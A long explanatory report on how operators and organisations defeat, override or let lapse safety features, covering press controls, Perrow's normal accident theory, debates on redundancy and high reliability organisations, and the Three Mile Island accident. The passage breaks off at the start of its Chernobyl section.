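# How operators and organisations undermine safety features in complex systems

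## What counts as undermining a safety feature

A safety feature, or safeguard, is any device, alarm, rule or human check added to a system to prevent an accident or limit its harm. Examples include machine guards, the alarms on hospital monitors, cockpit checklists and the second signature on a dangerous order. Many safeguards fail because operators switch them off, ignore them or rely on them too heavily, or because organisations let them lapse or reward people who work around them. Researchers have studied the problem mostly in factories, power stations, aircraft and hospitals. It now also concerns companies that let AI systems take actions on computers while a person checks what they do.

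A mechanical power press, which shapes metal by driving a heavy ram down onto a die, is a simple first case. The worker puts a piece of metal in the die, starts the stroke, takes out the finished part and repeats this, often for a whole shift. To keep the worker's fingers out of the die, many presses have a two-hand control, which brings the ram down only when the worker presses two separate buttons together. The buttons must also be far enough from the die that a hand cannot reach it before the ram stops. *Two-hand controls* (2020), a guidance sheet from the International Social Security Association, assumes that a hand moves at 1,600 millimetres a second. If the ram takes a fifth of a second to stop, a hand can travel 320 millimetres in that time, so the buttons must be at least that far away.

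If the worker tapes one button down, one hand can feed in the next piece while the other starts the stroke, and the work goes faster. The press still has its two-hand control, but nothing keeps the free hand out of the die. *Safeguarding Equipment and Protecting Employees from Amputations* (US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, 2007) lists two-hand controls "bridged or tied-down" among its examples of failed protection on presses. It also lists a co-worker pressing the buttons while the operator's hands are still in the die.

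Bypassing a safeguard means disabling it or working around it so that it no longer acts, as the worker with the tape has done. Machine designers call this "defeat" and plan for it. The tape would not work on a press built to current US rules. OSHA (1992) explained in a letter that the two buttons must be pressed within a small fraction of a second of each other, so the press will not run if one is already down. The tape works only on presses with older or incorrectly set up controls. Older controls can still be lawful, because the current federal rule (eCFR) requires the worker to release both buttons before an interrupted stroke can resume only on controls made and installed since 31 August 1971.

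Workers have found methods besides tape. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2019), the international standard for two-hand controls, has separate clauses on preventing people from working both buttons with one hand, with the hand and elbow of the same arm, with the forearms, or with one hand and another part of the body.

### Kinds of safeguard and what they need from people

The two-hand control is one of many safeguards that people can undermine. Six kinds of safeguard cover most of the cases that investigators and researchers describe, and each works only if people do their part.

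| Kind | How it protects | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| Interlock | Makes a dangerous action impossible until a safe condition holds, for instance by cutting the power while a guard is open | Leave it in place and test it |
| Automatic shutdown | Stops the process when a measurement passes a limit | Maintain the sensors, set the limits correctly, and put up with the stops |
| Alarm | Signals that something is wrong | Notice it, believe it and know how to respond |
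| Redundant equipment | A second component does the job if the first one fails | Keep the spare in working order, and repair the first component instead of running on the spare |
| Procedure | Sets out the safe way to do a task | Know the steps and follow them when nobody is looking; keep the rules workable |
| Human approval | Holds an action back until a person agrees to it | Read each request, understand it, and be ready to refuse |

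These kinds differ mainly in how much they depend on someone paying attention at the moment of danger. Regulators rank them on roughly that basis. OSHA counts barriers, and devices that prevent or stop a dangerous motion, as primary methods. Warning signals, signs and written procedures are secondary, and an employer may rely on them only where a primary method is not feasible. OSHA does not count an emergency stop button as safeguarding, because it does nothing until an employee recognises the hazard and presses it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) similarly warns companies not to assume that an operator will always be present, detect the problem and act at once, or that people will always follow procedures. By this reasoning, human approval is among the weaker kinds, since it fails whenever the person approving stops paying attention.

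The stronger kinds of safety feature also depend on people, but at a different time. According to OSHA's guide, the operator may make five of the eight machine safeguarding devices in its table ineffective, and some designs of interlocked guard are easy to defeat.

### Five ways to lose the protection

A safeguard can be present, and can appear on every inspection list, while it protects nobody. There are five routes to that state.

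1. People bypass the safeguard. The worker tapes down a button.
2. People override its warning, which means that they go ahead against a warning or block the safeguard has already given. In an example from HPOG's *Human error and non compliance*, an oil-industry briefing note, a tanker driver expects to load 4,500 litres, the overfill protection stops the flow at 3,400, and he may decide that the probe is faulty and override it without checking.
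3. The organisation lets the safeguard decay. SHP's *Custom Insulation fined after worker's hand severed in roller press* describes a British factory where the interlock trips were not working and nobody was checking them.
4. People use up the added margin by taking more risk, which researchers call risk compensation. A driver with better brakes follows the car in front more closely.
5. People rely on the safeguard and stop watching. A machine operator who trusts a sensor to hold the ram reaches into the die without first making sure that the press is off.

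The routes overlap. OSHA describes a worker at a press brake, a machine that bends sheet metal, who was protected by a light curtain, a set of beams that stops the machine when a hand breaks them. Someone had switched off three or four inches of the beams for an earlier job, as certain work on these machines requires, and nobody had switched them back on. The worker was adjusting a part when he accidentally stepped on the foot pedal, and he lost three fingertips. Neglect had turned a legitimate adjustment into a bypass, and the injured man may not have known about the gap. Overriding can also develop from alarm fatigue, in which people pay less and less attention to alarms that are frequent and seldom matter, until they silence them more from habit than by decision.

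Risk compensation and over-reliance are harder to detect than other ways of undermining a safety feature, because the device itself still works. An inspector who tests the driver's brakes will find that they work, even if having them has made the driver less careful. Detecting that change requires comparing how people behave with and without the safeguard.

Over-reliance is also hard to prove after the event. OSHA investigated an amputation on a 60-ton press in the area of its Omaha office. The press had a two-hand control 22 inches from the die and a presence sensor, which signals the machine to stop when any part of the operator's body enters the sensor's field. A worker reached in without hand tools to clear a jam, and the press cycled a second time. The sensor had failed, and OSHA points out that a control system that met the reliability standard should have stopped the press when the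 sensor failed. The man may have been counting on the sensor, or he may equally have reached in by reflex, as people do when a machine jams. A drop in vigilance around automation that usually works is called automation complacency, but one can rarely tell from an accident report what a person was paying attention to.

### Errors, shortcuts and the decisions behind them

The remedy depends partly on what the person intended. HSE defines an error as an unintended action or decision. Some errors are slips and lapses, such as pressing the wrong button or forgetting a step. Training does not eliminate these, but better design can make them rarer. In other errors, the person does the wrong thing believing it to be right. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule or procedure, though HSE stresses that violations are usually well-meant. People take shortcuts to get the job done, often because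 the task or equipment is badly designed.

*Managing human reliability*, from Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum, distinguishes four types of violation, and taping down the buttons on a press could be any of them. The violation is routine if the whole shift does it and the foreman ignores it. It is situational if the parts are so awkward that nobody can load them by the rules. It is exceptional if a worker does it once, in unusual circumstances, and reckless if the worker knows the danger to himself and others and does it anyway. Disciplining the worker makes some sense in the reckless case, but in the situational case it would leave the next worker with the same awkward parts.

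Errors and shortcuts are not always clearly distinct. HSE notes that investigators often take a mistake for a violation when the person never learned the safe procedure. The tanker driver's case involves both, since he misreads the situation and therefore overrides the protection on purpose.

This report excludes sabotage. *Human factors*, from Australia's offshore energy regulator, NOPSEMA, distinguishes sabotage from human error because the saboteur intends the damage and succeeds in causing it. A worker who tapes down a button, by contrast, wants to make more parts by the end of the shift without injury. This report is about how people who want a system to run safely, or at least have no wish to harm it, come to remove its protection.

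An operator's act usually has behind it someone else's earlier decision, such as buying the press with the old control, setting the hourly target, or choosing a guard that gets in the way. OSHA warns employers that employees may override a guard that interferes with their work. In one of its case histories, an operator lost three fingers while bending small parts on a press brake. The operator on the previous shift had told the supervisor how close the fingers came to the machine, and the supervisor had replied that nothing could be done and that the operator should be careful.

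Standards writers now treat the motive for defeating a safety feature as something engineers can reduce through design. The final draft of ISO's standard on interlocks, *Safety of machinery* (2024), defines defeat as a "reasonably foreseeable action" that people carry out by hand or with readily available objects, such as keys, coins, adhesive tape, string and wire. If defeat is foreseeable, the designer shares responsibility for it. The edition that ISO published later that year has a chapter on designing interlocks to minimise the motivation to defeat them.

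Two recent American cases show how the act and the decision come apart. In June 2026 the US Department of Labor (2026) announced that OSHA had cited the company behind a Piggly Wiggly supermarket after a worker lost four fingers in a commercial grinder. The worker was cleaning the machine when a colleague stepped on the foot pedal and started it. The colleague's step looks like an ordinary slip. OSHA's most serious charge was against the employer, for wilfully bypassing the grinder's guards, without which the slip would probably have done less harm. Cal/OSHA (2026), the Californian regulator, reported penalties of $212,850 against a sheet metal company in San Jose. An employee there had lost a finger in June 2025 in a press brake that was running without its guard, a year after a nearly identical amputation at the same company and an earlier round of citations. Whoever started the machine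 that day, the company had had twelve months to fit the guard. (A citation gives the regulator's side only. The San Jose company has appealed, and the supermarket company had the right to contest its penalties.)

### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

The press is simple enough that anyone can see what the tape does. The worker who applies it knows which risk he is taking, even if he misjudges it, and any harm is confined to the press. In much larger systems, such as nuclear power stations and chemical plants, workers can fail to see which risk they are taking, and the harm can spread. In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow (1999) argued that failures in such systems are inevitable and that extra safeguards can create new kinds of accident. Two of his terms have become standard.

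A system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can readily see. Ohio University's *Book Review Normal Accidents*, a set of course notes on the book, gives an example from the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Maintenance staff had left two valves closed on the emergency water supply, and a repair tag hanging from a switch hid one of the two lights that might have alerted the operators. The tag was itself a small safety measure, and it is hard to imagine a designer thinking to check whether it would cover another one.

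A tightly coupled system has so little slack that a disturbance spreads before people can step in. In 1980, at the North Anna nuclear plant in Virginia, a janitor's shirt caught on the handle of a circuit breaker. That cut power to the control rod mechanism, and the reactor shut down automatically before anyone could unhook the shirt. A press shop has more slack, so one machine can stand idle all afternoon while the others work through a bin of parts. The North Anna shutdown worked as designed, but Ohio University notes that it cost consumers several hundred thousand dollars. Such costs give an operating company a reason to want less sensitive shutdown systems.

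In an interactively complex plant, a technician who disables an alarm cannot know everything that depended on it. If the plant is also tightly coupled, the technician may have no chance to switch the alarm back on after finding out.

### The evidence and its weak points

Accident investigations supply the richest detail, but they cover only cases that ended badly, and they are prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to judge past decisions by an outcome that the people involved could not know. Histories of organisations follow decisions over years, but each rests on a few cases and on the historian's reading of them. Surveys and official records provide numbers but miss many events. Texas Public Radio's *Workplace amputations are on the rise* (2026) counts more than 26,000 American workplace amputations from 2015 through 2024, based on reports to OSHA, but also cites a 2018 government audit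 that estimated half of all severe accidents go unreported. Experiments can isolate a cause, but the volunteers usually have little at stake. Road statistics cover real crashes, but too many other things change at the same time to isolate a cause. Logs of people supervising AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by acting on computers) record that someone clicked "approve", but not whether that person read the request. AI companies choose what to disclose when they report on their own incidents. Trials of remedies come closest to showing what works, but a trial that ends after a few months cannot show whether people later went back to bypassing the safety feature.

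## Theories of how added safeguards cause accidents

Perrow published *Normal Accidents* in 1984, five years after the accident at Three Mile Island. At the time, most people who studied accidents looked for an operator's mistake or a broken part, and recommended better training and more backup equipment. Perrow argued that extra backup could be part of the problem. This view became known as normal accident theory, and most later work on how safeguards cause accidents either builds on it or attacks it.

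### Perrow's argument

In *Accidents, Normal*, a 2001 encyclopedia article, Perrow argued that any part of a system can fail, including its procedures, operators and supplies, because nothing that people design, build and run is perfect. People therefore add backups, buffers and alarms. Occasionally, two or more small failures interact in a way that designers did not foresee and training did not cover, and together they bypass the safeguards and confuse the operators. If the system is also tightly coupled, the failures spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called the result a normal accident, or system accident.

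In a passage reproduced in *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), a set of extracts from the book, Perrow explained that "normal" describes a property of the system, not how often accidents happen. He gave the example of death, which is normal for people although each person dies only once.

Perrow also held that safeguards add to the danger, because each one is another part that can fail in its own ways and has its own connections to the rest of the system. He gave the example of a check valve, which engineers place between two tanks to stop liquid flowing backwards. Liquid normally flows the right way, so the valve stays open for years while dirt, corrosion or a weakened spring makes it unreliable. When the pressure reverses, the valve may not close. It may also close and then fail to reopen, causing a blockage that could not have happened without the valve.

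Space engineers met the same problem when one of the Ranger probes reached the moon with its power supplies drained. A testing circuit, fitted as a safety device, had short-circuited on the way. An engineer whom Perrow cites concluded that adding redundant equipment also adds chances for a device to act when it should not. E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, blamed added complexity for common-cause failures, in which one event defeats several safeguards that the designers had counted as independent. Engineers had often added that complexity to prevent such failures.

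In 1980, a safeguard at NORAD, the American missile-warning headquarters, caused a false warning of nuclear attack in an unexpected way. To prove that the lines to its command posts were working, NORAD's equipment sent them a continuous test message in the same format as a real attack warning, with the number of missiles set to zero. When a chip worth 46 cents failed, some of the zeros became twos, and bomber crews started their engines. Perrow's point holds here, but redundancy also helped expose the error. NORAD's staff soon knew that the alarm was false because neither the satellites nor the radar, which were also redundant, had picked up a launch.

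Interactions can also arise because two things happen to be close together. The tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi, gashing its hull where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, leaked around a shaft into the engine room and exploded. The crew fought the fire with water, which spread the burning oil, and the fire passed through an important fire door that someone had tied open. Tying a door open is an ordinary bypass, like taping down a button on a press, but nobody on the tanker had reason to connect that door with a scrape on the hull.

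### How operators spend the added margin

Perrow's other mechanism, risk compensation, needs no hidden connections. Owners and operators spend the added margin on speed or output.

Perrow gives the example of a new truck braking system that was less likely to fail on mountain descents. He says accidents did not decline, because drivers who trusted their brakes drove faster to save time and money. This explanation is plausible, but accident counts alone cannot establish it. That would also require evidence of whether drivers sped up and whether traffic or loads changed.

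Perrow's maritime example is radar. A captain who can see other ships through fog has less reason to slow down, and sailors came to speak of "radar-assisted collisions". WorkBoat's *Learning from experience part III* applies the phrase to a 1956 collision near the Nantucket lightship, when two ships approached each other almost head-on, in poor visibility and at relatively high speed. Phillips (online 2009), in *The Avoidance of Accidents at Sea*, a paper much older than its online date, counted 60 collisions in the English Channel in the eight years to May 1963 and 94 in the next eight, and thought radar was a likely reason for the increase. These counts are not adjusted for the number of ships using the Channel, which could explain most of the rise if it grew by half over the same years.

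Owners and captains can use up a ship's safety margin even without a new device. In 1967 the captain of the *Torrey Canyon* took his tanker through the Scilly Islands to save about six hours, because missing the tide at his destination would have meant waiting five days. He was going at full speed when he met fishing boats, and he turned too late, partly because he had left the helm on automatic. The ship spilled 100,000 tons of oil. Perrow concluded that the pressure to deliver had reduced the slack and so made the system more tightly coupled, which on his account means that coupling depends on the schedule as well as the design.

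Warnings also lose their value as people add more of them. *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (Perrow, 1981) remarks that if people heeded warnings, a plant would need only a few. Alarms always outnumber accidents, so an operator who blames a faulty dial is often right. The regulator had the same problem on a larger scale, because utilities sent it about 2,000 reports of significant events a year and it had no reasonable system for analysing them.

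### The Fermi reactor

Writers on this subject most often cite the Fermi reactor, a demonstration plant near Monroe, Michigan, that used molten sodium as its coolant. An advisory committee on reactor safety had insisted on an extra safety device made of zirconium sheet metal. The builders did not secure the metal well enough, and it did not appear on the blueprints. In 1966 the flowing sodium tore a piece loose and carried it to where it blocked the coolant. Part of the core overheated and melted, and two of the four damaged fuel assemblies welded together.

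Perrow classified the Fermi accident as a component failure accident rather than a normal accident, meaning that the failures followed each other in a sequence designers could have anticipated. Stronger fastenings would probably have prevented it. Some later analyses suggested operator error, although the plant had no clear procedure for such an event, and an earlier shutdown might have done more damage by cooling the metal too suddenly. Fermi is good evidence that a safeguard can start an accident, but not that the accident was inevitable or that the reactor would have been safer with fewer safeguards overall.

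Perrow believed that some accidents were inevitable, so he compared how much harm each technology could do with what it would cost to do without it. On that basis, he would have abandoned nuclear power and nuclear weapons, restricted some shipping and DNA research, and kept chemical plants and air traffic control while trying to improve them.

### Sagan on why redundancy backfires

The political scientist Scott Sagan developed the case against redundancy in more detail. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he studied accidents and near misses in the American handling of nuclear weapons and judged that Perrow's theory explained them better than its more optimistic rival. After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan warned that more guards could reduce security through common-cause failure,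 people leaving the job to each other, and overcompensation.

Common-cause failure makes redundancy less effective than it would be if devices failed independently. Suppose a safety device fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If a second device fails equally often and independently, both fail together once in 10,000 times. Now suppose a tenth of each device's failures come from a cause they share. In 10,000 occasions, the shared cause disables both devices 10 times. Each device also fails 90 times from other causes, and these failures coincide 0.81 times on average (0.009 × 0.009 × 10,000). Both devices therefore fail together about 11 times in 10,000, eleven times as often as a designer who assumed independence would expect.

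| Number of devices | Joint failures in 10,000, if independent | Joint failures in 10,000, if a tenth share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 | about 11 |
| 3 | 0.01 | about 10 |

A third redundant device makes almost no difference when the same cause can disable all three. An airliner that took off from Miami in the 1980s had three engines and could fly on the other two if one failed, but all three lost oil pressure on the same flight. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, traced this to mechanics who had fitted new oil plugs to every engine without the sealing rings.

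Even so, two devices with a shared weakness are about nine times better than one. Common-cause failure reduces the benefit of redundancy, but the extra device does net harm only if something else also goes wrong.

Added safeguards may cause accidents because people leave the job to each other. If one inspector catches 90% of defects, 10% get through. If a second inspector works just as hard, and their misses are independent, only 1% get through. But each may relax, knowing that the other is there. If both drop to catching 60%, 16% of defects get past both (0.4 × 0.4), which is more than one careful inspector would miss. The break-even point is about 68% each, so the inspectors must relax a good deal before adding the second does harm, unless they also tend to miss the same defects.

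In 1994 two American fighter pilots shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq. The second pilot was supposed to confirm independently what the helicopters were. *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004) recounts that the second pilot could not see them clearly and reported only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly.

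Overcompensation is the organisational version of the truck driver's behaviour. Suppose a plant needs its safety device once a year and, with one device, can expect a failure every 100 years. The managers fit a second device, believe the chance of both failing when needed is 1 in 10,000, and run the plant so hard that it needs them 100 times a year. By their reckoning, they can still expect a failure every 100 years. Because of the shared cause, they should expect a joint failure about every nine years. Something similar happened before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), say that the decision to launch rested partly on confidence in a backup sealing ring, which failed because the first ring did.

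These calculations show that redundancy can backfire, but they don't measure how often it does. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Common-cause failure could make the system backfire, and guards relying on each other made that worse, but overcompensation did not make it backfire. However, such a simulation mostly shows what follows from its assumptions, and real managers may overcompensate more than the simulated ones.

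In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, a reply to Sagan, Bunn suggested further ways a larger guard force might do worse. For instance, guards might stop feeling like valued members of a team. Interviews with guards at American nuclear plants gave him some support. He also noted, as Sagan had acknowledged, that such arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought. More guards might still bring a substantial benefit.

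### The case for high reliability organisations

Perrow believed that organisations running complex, tightly coupled systems need both centralised and decentralised control. Tight coupling requires centralised control because there is no time for discussion and only people at the top of the organisation see the whole system. Complexity requires decentralised control because only the people close to the equipment can make sense of a strange combination of small failures. Perrow thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for an organisation to have both at once.

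Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick replied that some organisations run hazardous operations for long periods with very few accidents. They called these high reliability organisations. Their best-known example is the aircraft carrier, where crews launch and land jets on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel and weapons. Roberts proposed that an organisation qualifies if it could have had a catastrophe tens of thousands of times but did not.

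The high reliability school's strongest point is that its researchers studied successful operations. A theory built only from accidents could easily mistake a common condition for a cause. Perrow himself complained that when investigators find conditions A and B after an accident, nobody looks at the plants that had A and B but no accident.

They also described how people work on a carrier. According to Leveson and colleagues, who summarise the school before criticising it, a carrier keeps the Navy's chain of command, but even the lowest-ranking sailor may abort a landing. In a crisis, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decisions. Anyone who notices a fault is responsible for it until someone able to fix it takes over. The crew trains constantly and treats small errors as useful information. Its members also worry that long success will make them think they have prepared for everything.

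Such habits bear on Sagan's second reason, that people leave the job to each other. On a carrier, at least three people control the setting of the arresting gear, the cables that stop a landing aircraft, and the officer in charge of flight operations oversees them. If each of them expects the others to make mistakes, and would be ashamed to let one pass, a second check need not weaken the first. The inspectors' drop from 90% to 60% in the calculation was only an assumption. The high reliability school can fairly argue that how much people relax depends on the organisation, and that Perrow and Sagan gave too little weight to organisations where people do not relax.

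### An engineering reply to both schools

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her co-authors think that both Perrow's school and the high reliability school are mistaken. They argue that the organisations the high reliability school studied were neither interactively complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic control is safe because its designers split the sky into sectors, limited what passes between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. The high reliability researchers observed aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could delay or divert flights in bad weather. La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote that people in these organisations have "nearly full knowledge" of the technical side of their work, and Perrow never claimed that accidents were inevitable under those conditions.

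A sailor's right to abort a landing is less impressive given that the sea around a carrier is mostly empty, so sending an aircraft round again is almost always safe. It may not be safe at a busy airport. Leveson and colleagues mention pilots who correctly broke off a landing and came too close to an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Neither the pilots nor the controllers could see enough of the whole system to prevent this.

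The examples also suit the school because safety conflicts less with the mission there. Air traffic control exists largely to keep aircraft apart, whereas a chemical company exists to sell chemicals, and a manager who stops production there suffers for it. A good record also does not prove that the habits researchers saw in an organisation produced it. Roberts's test is loose as well, since almost any hazardous operation could have failed at every second of the day. Landing on an aircraft carrier has a higher accident rate than many other risky activities.

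A defender of the school could reply that keeping a system loosely coupled may be part of a good organisation's work. Air traffic controllers, for example, maintain the spacing between aircraft hour by hour, even though airlines would like more flights. This would support the researchers' account of the organisations they visited, but it would not show that the same habits work in a system that cannot be made loosely coupled.

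Dulac and colleagues criticise Perrow for considering only one engineering remedy, redundancy. They agree that redundancy adds complexity and encourages people to take risks, but they rank it among the least effective ways of making a system safe. Engineers can often remove a hazard altogether, for example by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one. They can also simplify the design, or shape connectors so that nobody can join the wrong wires. Some protections, such as lifeboats on a ship, don't require the designer to foresee what will cause the accident.

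They give the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example of an accident that redundancy could not have prevented. Engineers knew that the lander's legs would produce a brief signal as they unfolded during the descent. The software treated this signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut off the engines. Every part had worked as specified, so a spare leg or a second copy of the software would have made no difference.

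This is a strong objection to the idea that every attempt at safety adds complexity. It describes Perrow less fairly, because he also wanted dangerous systems redesigned to be simpler and more loosely coupled, or moved away from cities. Some of the recommended alternatives, such as interlocks and monitoring, also add parts that can fail or that people may be tempted to bypass. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether owners will pay for simplicity. Leveson and her co-authors treat that as a trade-off that engineers can inform and society must settle. Perrow expected owners to keep choosing the efficient design, because much of the harm from a catastrophe falls on other people.

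### Whether the theory can be refuted

Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, conclude that Perrow's theory that accidents are inevitable but rare does not appear to be refutable. A normal accident may still happen however long a system has run without one, and whether an accident counts as normal depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. They would still teach the theory, because designers continue to act as though it were false.

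Perrow charted industries by complexity and coupling, and admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred an industry's position from a rough idea of how often it had system accidents. If so, the chart cannot explain the accidents. He seems to have reasoned this way again about the year 2000 computer problem. Many people had feared that date errors would set off a chain of breakdowns, but the many failures that occurred stayed isolated. Perrow gave some credit to the repairs made beforehand, but also concluded from the absence of a catastrophe that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought.

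Leveson and colleagues tried to test Perrow's chart against accident rates. Nuclear weapons and commercial aircraft are in its most dangerous corner, yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. Mining and manufacturing are in safer parts, yet mines, refineries and chemical plants have bad safety records. The test is weaker than it looks because the chart lists chemical plants separately from most manufacturing, in the dangerous corner. The chart is also about system accidents, whereas most deaths in mines come from ordinary component failures. A fair test would count only system accidents, which would require agreement on which accidents qualify.

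Wallace and Briggle, in an encyclopedia entry on normal accident theory, treat the Challenger disaster as confirming the theory. But Perrow said that Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill were not system accidents, because people at every level had made large and avoidable mistakes. Near misses are just as ambiguous, since Sagan's accounts of nuclear weapons incidents can show either how close the United States came to disaster or how well its safeguards held.

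Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, has made the most sustained criticism of normal accident theory. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, he objects that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, that its vague concepts leave even that category unclear, and that it appears to be wrong in some crucial respects. Perrow's own estimates support the first objection. He estimated that American nuclear plants filed about 3,000 event reports a year, that a tenth of these described accidents, and that 5 to 10% of those accidents were system accidents. System accidents therefore numbered 15 to 30 a year, or at most 1% of reports.

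Hopkins also rejects later attempts to widen the theory. Sagan had added the limits of human reasoning and the rivalry between groups inside an organisation, and Perrow welcomed both. Hopkins argues that these additions replace the theory with a different one. If rivalry and poor judgement explain the accidents, complexity and coupling explain less. *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (Hopkins, 2001) questions even the case from which Perrow began, and offers management failures as an alternative to his technological explanation.

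Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker found a way to measure complexity and coupling in the petroleum industry, and Perrow reported that their results supported his theory. Measuring the plants directly avoids the circularity in his chart. Such a study can show that complex, tightly coupled plants have more accidents, which Leveson and her co-authors already accept, but it cannot show that the accidents were unavoidable. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, observes that the core arguments between the two schools have hardly changed, and notes the common complaint that neither side defines its main concepts precisely.

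Perrow's narrower claims are easier to check. Researchers can measure whether truck drivers go faster with better brakes, or whether inspectors relax when they work in pairs, without having to decide how complex a system is.

### Normal accidents in writing on AI

AI researchers have drawn on both schools. In *Regulating for "Normal AI Accidents"* (2018), Matthijs Maas argued that AI systems are prone to the kind of accidents Perrow described and that regulators should prepare for them. Thomas Dietterich wrote in *Robust artificial intelligence and robust human organizations*, from the same year, that an AI system doing high-risk work and the people around it must together function as a high reliability organisation.

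Robert Williams and Roman Yampolskiy combined the two theories in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), which offers a way to judge an AI application by properties such as its coupling, instead of searching for a single root cause after an accident. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (2023), by Federico Bianchi and two colleagues, is closest to Perrow's pessimism. It predicts that algorithms will increasingly interact with one another directly and form tightly coupled systems, and that a normal accident is only a matter of time. Researchers could check the prediction about coupling by looking at how companies connect their systems, but the prediction of an accident has no deadline, so it is open to the same objection that Silvast and Kelman made to Perrow.

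## Accident investigations in which protection was off, overridden or out of service

An investigation of one accident can usually establish which safeguards were not working, who disabled them and why, but it cannot settle whether the accident was inevitable. A thorough investigator also asks whether the accident would have happened even if the safeguards had been working. Any large plant has some protection out of service on an ordinary day, so someone who looks for a disabled safeguard after a disaster will probably find one, but it may not have contributed to the accident.

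In the five accidents below, people had cut back, switched off, removed or overridden some form of protection. Working safeguards would almost certainly have prevented the harm at Three Mile Island and in the Therac-25 overdoses. It is less clear whether they would have prevented it at Bhopal and on the Deepwater Horizon. At Chernobyl, one of the blocked protections might have destroyed the reactor sooner if it had been active.

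### Three Mile Island

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant began with a fairly ordinary fault. At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and eight seconds later the reactor shut itself down. Shutting down a reactor ends the chain reaction, but the radioactive material in the core keeps producing heat, at first about 6% as much as before, so water must continue to cover the fuel. A relief valve that had opened to let off pressure should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water drained through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

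The plant's emergency pumps, a safeguard for this situation, started automatically about two minutes into the accident and began forcing in 1,000 gallons of water a minute. A few minutes later an operator, Edward Frederick, turned one pump off and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. Much of the core then lost its covering of water for long periods, and the metal casing failed on about 90% of the fuel rods.

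Frederick was following his training. Operators judged how much water was in the whole system by the level in one tank, the pressurizer, which normally holds water with a cushion of steam above it. Their instructors had warned them never to let the system "go solid", meaning fill completely with water, because they would have trouble controlling the pressure and might damage the equipment. The level in the tank was rising, so Frederick concluded that the emergency pumps were adding too much water. But water in the reactor was boiling, and the steam was pushing the remaining water up into the tank. The gauge was probably correct, as Physics Today pointed out, but it measured the water in the tank, and the operators needed to know how much was in the core.

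Other instruments misled them too. A light on the panel showed that the valve had received the signal to close, which they took to mean it had closed. The drain pipe below the valve was hot, and one of the plant's procedures gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve. But a valve had been leaking for some time, and the pipe was often about that hot anyway. When the reading climbed further, eventually to 285°F, the shift supervisor attributed it to heat left over from the valve's brief opening. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and one operator later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away.

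President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island to investigate. Its report, *The Need For Change* (1979), found that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the emergency pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open. The two closed valves on the emergency water supply kept water from the steam generators for eight minutes. The commission judged that this did not significantly affect the outcome, although it distracted the operators while they were trying to work out what was wrong.

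Earlier investigations had blamed operator error. The commission agreed that the operators' actions had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but did not think this explained much. Its best evidence was an incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open there, the level in the pressurizer rose while the pressure fell, and the operators cut back the emergency water. The reactor was running at only 9% power, someone closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, and no serious harm followed. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote in a memo that at full power the core would quite possibly have been uncovered, and he urged the company to send operators clear instructions. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and an engineer at another utility raised similar concerns.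 The operators at Three Mile Island had received no new instructions when the same thing happened there 18 months later.

These warnings count against Perrow's reading of the accident as an unforeseeable interaction, and in favour of Hopkins's view that managers had failed. The commission's conclusion that an accident like Three Mile Island was "eventually inevitable" resembles Perrow's view, but the commission based it on poor training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room, all of which the industry could have put right.

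The commission also found that regulators had hardly considered that operators might interfere with a safety system. Roger Mattson, who ran the NRC's division of systems safety, described a "mindset" in which engineers assumed that operators could only improve on what the equipment did by itself, so leaving them out of the calculations seemed cautious. Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer on the commission, thought his colleagues had understated how well the equipment had performed, but he agreed that the operators' ability to defeat the safety system had received too little attention.

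### Chernobyl

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986 happened during a safety test. If the plant lost its electricity supply, the pumps that circulate cooling water would be without power for a time. The engineers wanted to know whether a turbine still spinning down could drive the pumps and shorten that gap. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the test plan included isolating the emergency cooling system so that it would not start up needlessly.

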